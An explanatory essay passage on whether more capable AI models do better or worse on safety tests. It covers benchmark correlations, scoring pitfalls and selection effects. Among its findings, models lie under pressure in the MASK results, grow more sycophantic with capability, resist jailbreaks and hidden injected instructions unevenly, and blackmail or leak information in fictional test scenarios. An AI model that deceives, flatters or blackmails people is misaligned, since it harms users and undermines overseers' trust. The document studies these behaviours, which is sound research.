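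More control is also needed when losses can be extreme. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines", where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each additional nine cuts failures by a factor of ten. With K at 0.9, raising C from 99% to 99.9% cuts unwanted results from 9 in 1,000 attempts to 0.9, but raises effectiveness only from 0.891 to 0.899. A customer would hardly notice that rise, and a trial of a few hundred tasks probably couldn't detect it, so effectiveness is a poor measure of control at the levels where further control may matter most.

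Counting harm per task also leaves out what happens before anyone uses a system. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds a fuller model in which the danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Some of the risk builds up each month that a system of a given capability is in use. Each increase in capability adds more risk, because training a stronger system is itself dangerous. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later risk, so it helps most when done early.

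Gan considers a developer that uses 50% of its computing power to make models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe during 18 months of rapid progress is 75%. If the developer moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, the chance falls to 51%, and customers lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have had during the period. These figures follow from assumptions about risk and aren't forecasts. In this scenario, every new level of capability still arrives on the same date, but the developer becomes considerably safer and its customers get less use from it.

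## Do more capable AI models score better or worse on safety tests?

Researchers have compared dozens of AI models to see whether the more capable ones do better on safety tests. They mostly measure capability, usually with exam-style questions, because measuring effectiveness would require people to work with and without each model. Capability is an imperfect stand-in for effectiveness. For example, the programmers in Becker and colleagues' trial worked more slowly with AI models than without them, even though the models had impressive benchmark scores.

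Most of the results are rank correlations. Researchers put the models in order of capability, put them in order of safety, and calculate how well the two orders agree. Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. Four models have ranks that differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0. Because the formula uses only ranks, a high correlation can come from tiny differences in safety.

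### Capable models know more, including about weapons

Ren, Basart and colleagues made the first broad comparison of this kind in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then combined each model's scores into one number using the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This number captured about 71% of the variation, so it describes the models' general capability fairly well.

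They ran the same models on safety tests and reversed some of the scores so that a higher one always meant safer.

| What a safe model does | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises right and wrong in everyday situations | ETHICS | +0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | +0.81 |
| Gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | +0.79 |
| Resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat its safety training) | three sets of attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
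| Avoids seeking power and doing harm in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −0.46 to −0.53 |
| Doesn't just repeat the answer a user prefers | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The tests at both ends of the table measure knowledge, which explains their results, since more capable models know more. A model can do well on ETHICS by knowing what people consider wrong. On WMDP, each correct answer about viruses or software flaws lowers the safety score. That makes a strong negative correlation between capability and safety almost inevitable, but the result does confirm that we can rely less on models being unable to cause harm as they improve.

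Results varied more on tests of what a model tends to do. More capable models were clearly more sycophantic, but capability was only weakly correlated with jailbreak results. With 26 models, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than 0.39 in either direction about one time in 20, and two of the three jailbreak correlations were weaker than that. Three tests of bias also gave weak correlations, between −0.37 and +0.33.

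Ren and colleagues warn against guessing from a test's subject whether its scores will track capability, because the scoring method can matter just as much. One example is calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. But the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, gives the first 0.09 and the second 0.24, where lower is better, because it also penalises wrong answers. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

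Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher scores on those tests as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

#### Knowing the truth and telling it

Developers have often used TruthfulQA as a test of honesty, but a model can do well on it just by knowing more. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separated honesty from knowledge in *The MASK Benchmark*. They gave a model a prompt that pressured it to say something false, then asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms. They treated its consistent answer as its belief, and counted a lie if its statement under pressure contradicted that belief.

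Ten leading models lied in 27% to 63% of cases. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Larger models got more of the facts right but were more likely to contradict them under pressure.

Some of that decline in honesty may come from the scoring. A model loses no points for evading the question or for having no consistent belief to contradict, so a weak model may seem honest partly because it lacks knowledge. Some prompts also asked for material to mislead other people, such as disinformation. A model that wrote it was doing what its user wanted, so the problem in those cases is misuse rather than poor control.

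### A failed attempt can count as safe

The same difficulty affects tests of AI agents. *AgentHarm* (2024) gives agents harmful tasks that take several steps, along with simulated tools. The score depends on how much of each task an agent completes, so it combines willingness with ability. That makes sense for measuring misuse, since an agent that agrees to help a criminal but can't do the work is little help.

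It makes less sense to reverse a model's score on harmful tasks and call the result safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit of safety tests for agents, and acknowledged that it counts a failed harmful attempt as safe. Suppose one model refuses 80% of harmful requests and fully completes the rest, while another never refuses but completes only a fifth of each task. Both get a safety score of 0.8. Better tools could make the second model much more dangerous without changing its willingness to help.

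In the audit, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score of 18 models, at 0.89. This small model got 30% on a set of hard science questions where guessing gets about 25%. It was also one of the worst at resisting instructions an attacker had hidden in its data, and when judging records of other agents' behaviour, it called 96% of the harmless ones unsafe. Its AgentHarm score might reflect refusals, incompetence or both.

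Other tests treat failed attempts differently. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 23 models on plans for robots and found that larger models looked safer mainly because more of their plans could be carried out. Among the 18 open-source models, planning ability improved with size about six times as fast as the tendency to plan safely. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, leaves out attempts that failed to run. It found that models better at following instructions tended to be safer, especially among proprietary models.

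An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. A weak model and a strong model each attempt 100 tasks that contain a hidden danger. The weak model completes 40 tasks and the strong model completes 90, and each avoids the danger in half of the tasks it completes.

| How the test treats failed attempts | Weak model's safety score | Strong model's safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as safe | 80% | 55% |
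| Counts them as unsafe | 20% | 45% |
| Leaves them out | 50% | 50% |

The more capable model can rate as less safe, safer or no different, depending on the scoring. If failed attempts do no harm, the more capable model causes more harm, with 45 dangerous results compared with the weaker model's 20. But the weaker model's 60 failures may matter more if people depend on the tasks.

A useless model can also score well as a judge of safety. In R-Judge, another test in the audit, models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would catch all of them, be right 53% of the time, and score 0.69. Five of the 21 models in the audit scored lower, although all five could tell safe records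 from unsafe ones to some extent.

### The answer changes with the choice of models

In an audit published as a 2026 preprint, independent researchers Wang and colleagues measured capability by combining a test of general knowledge with one of graduate-level science. Across 20 models, this measure had a correlation of +0.60 with success at simulated customer-service tasks. Success at these tasks is a closer measure of effectiveness than an exam score is, though nobody measured how the work would have gone without the models.

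In fictional scenarios where a model had a chance to blackmail someone or leak information, by contrast, more capable models tended to behave less safely. The correlation between capability and safe conduct was −0.44 across 21 models (95% interval −0.85 to +0.09), but it shrank to −0.16 (−0.54 to +0.22) when Wang and colleagues added newer models to make 40. Both intervals include zero, so capability and safe conduct may be unrelated in these scenarios.

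The correlation between the AgentHarm and R-Judge safety scores also disappeared when more models were included. It was −0.64 with seven models and +0.02 with 18. Among the seven, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to wrongly flag more of R-Judge's harmless records, so models seemed to have to give up one kind of safety for the other. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

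The audit also compared task success directly with safety, which is closer to Johnston's question. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found no clear link between success at customer service and scores on AgentHarm, R-Judge or a test of resistance to hidden instructions. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because with 18 models they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or stronger.

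A model's developer seemed to matter more than its capability. Among three models of about equal capability, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks 99% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.3 did so 70% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 19%. OpenAI's more capable models tended to behave better, with a correlation of +0.59 across eight models. Among Mistral's four models, each more capable model behaved worse than the last, though four models would fall into that order by chance one time in 24. Wang and colleagues caution that these results don't prove that developers' choices caused the differences, because the capability score they used may miss some of what agents can do.

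#### Safer advice, up to a point

Bad advice is a failure harm, so more capable models should give safer advice. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 messages from fictional people whose circumstances limit what they can do. The messages, based on reports from human rights organisations, hint at these limits without stating them. When a child in debt bondage at a Pakistani brick kiln asked for help, models suggested communicating clearly with his father and practising mindfulness.

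Iranmanesh and colleagues had an AI judge score 15 models' replies from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including whether the advice would be safe to follow and whether the person could act on it. They call the second quality "Capability", so the word does not mean general ability here. They conclude that safety does not follow capability. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability (3.63 versus 2.92) but slightly lower on safety (2.86 versus 2.95).

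The full results are more encouraging than this conclusion suggests. Across all 15 models, those that gave more practicable advice also tended to give safer advice (rank correlation about +0.87), and the four weakest models gave the least safe advice. But among the eight models with the most practicable advice, the correlation is only about +0.16. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, scored far above Kimi K2.6 for practicable advice (4.17 against 3.11) but almost the same for safety (3.08 against 3.06). Improving a poor adviser seems to make it much safer, but this may not be true of good advisers. The same judge gave both scores, which could inflate the correlations.

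Users would have trouble noticing when safety stopped improving. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.76 for tone, 1.68 points above its safety score. For GPT-OSS-20B, one of the weakest models, the gap was 0.18. The stronger models sound caring and well informed, which may lead people to trust advice that could get them arrested or hurt.

### Safety tests do not all measure the same thing

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests, 39 of them safety tests. Tests meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. Models' accuracy on BBQ, a test of bias, tracked their performance on reasoning tests more closely than their performance on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

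*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) looked for traits that could explain 134 models' scores on eight safety tests. A single trait accounted for only 47% of the variation in scores, while three accounted for 77%, which suggests that safety is not one trait. One of the three was strictness about refusing. Strict models did well on tests of harmful requests but badly on a test of over-refusal. Another trait, which covered TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, was almost unrelated to strictness.

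Making a model refuse more often can raise or lower its average safety score, depending on which tests the average includes. We would learn little from correlating capability with such an average, because the result would depend on which tests someone chose.

### What these correlations can't show

Most of the models in these studies were ones that developers had chosen to release. Developers tend to release models that seem useful and reasonably safe, which can create a correlation between capability and safety that doesn't exist among all the models they build.

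Suppose developers build 100 models, of which half are capable and half are safe, with no connection between the two, so there are 25 of each combination. If developers discard the 25 that are neither capable nor safe, all of the remaining weak models are safe but only half of the capable ones are, so capability will seem to make models dangerous. If developers instead hold back the 25 that are capable but unsafe, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, all of the released capable models are safe but only half of the weak ones are, so capability will seem to make models safe. Researchers who study only released models can't tell how much of a correlation comes from such decisions.

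A correlation across models also doesn't tell a developer what will happen if it improves one of them. Consider four invented models from two developers:

| | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Careless developer, old model | 40 | 60 |
| Careless developer, new model | 50 | 55 |
| Careful developer, old model | 70 | 85 |
| Careful developer, new model | 80 | 80 |

The rank correlation between capability and safety is +0.6, but both developers made their models less safe when they made them more capable. The correlation is positive only because the more careful developer also builds more capable models. A similar difference between developers could produce a negative correlation even if every improvement made a model safer. The effect on safety also depends on whether developers improve capability or control, as we saw in the simple model of harm, and we can't tell from an exam score which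 they improved.

Comparing models of different sizes from one family avoids some of these problems because the developer and much of the training stay the same. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that most studies relating safety to scale use two to five sizes or mix model families, which makes them unreliable for predicting how larger models will behave. On TruthfulQA, for example, larger models at first did worse because they repeated common misconceptions more often, but the trend reversed with still larger models.

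Even comparisons within one family of models can be misleading. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a preprint on Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that interpret images. "Language shortcuts" fell from 27.5% in the model with 7 billion parameters to 4.7% in the one with 72 billion, while "visual sycophancy" rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. The two figures add up to about 100% for each model, which suggests that they are shares of the same total. If so, one had to rise when the other fell, and the figures don't show whether the larger model failed more often.

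### Should safety research avoid making models more capable?

If many safety scores rise with capability anyway, a higher score is poor evidence that a new safety technique works. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore propose that researchers measure a technique's effect on general capability as well as on safety. Suppose two techniques each raise a safety score by 10 points, but one also makes the model better at everything else. Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer the one that affects only safety, because extra capability can help or harm. They want researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, and the most cautious ones to avoid increasing capability at all.

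Their example is anomaly detection, which means recognising that an input is unlike those a system learned from. Image classifiers tend to get better at this as they become more accurate, but some techniques improve it with hardly any gain in accuracy. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues apply the same idea to tests. They recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety test should report how closely its scores correlate with capability, and that researchers should concentrate on problems that won't go away as models become more capable.

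One objection is that some dangers appear only in very capable models, so researchers have to build such models to study those dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many other companies and researchers are already increasing capability, so safety researchers can wait for the results and work on neglected problems in the meantime. This is a good answer for most safety researchers, who would add little to capability. It is less helpful when a technique improves both safety and capability and nobody can separate the two effects.

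Making a system more capable often directly reduces the harm caused by its failures. When a sepsis model becomes more accurate, for example, the added accuracy protects patients. Better control also usually makes a system both more useful and safer. A rule that gives little credit for such improvements could undervalue some of the most effective ways to prevent harm.

Defenders of the rule can reply that companies already have commercial reasons to make products more accurate and obedient, so safety researchers should do the work that nobody else will pay for. This is a reasonable way to choose research projects, but it doesn't help a hospital choose between two sepsis models. The hospital needs to know which model will lead to fewer deaths, whether or not that model is also more capable.
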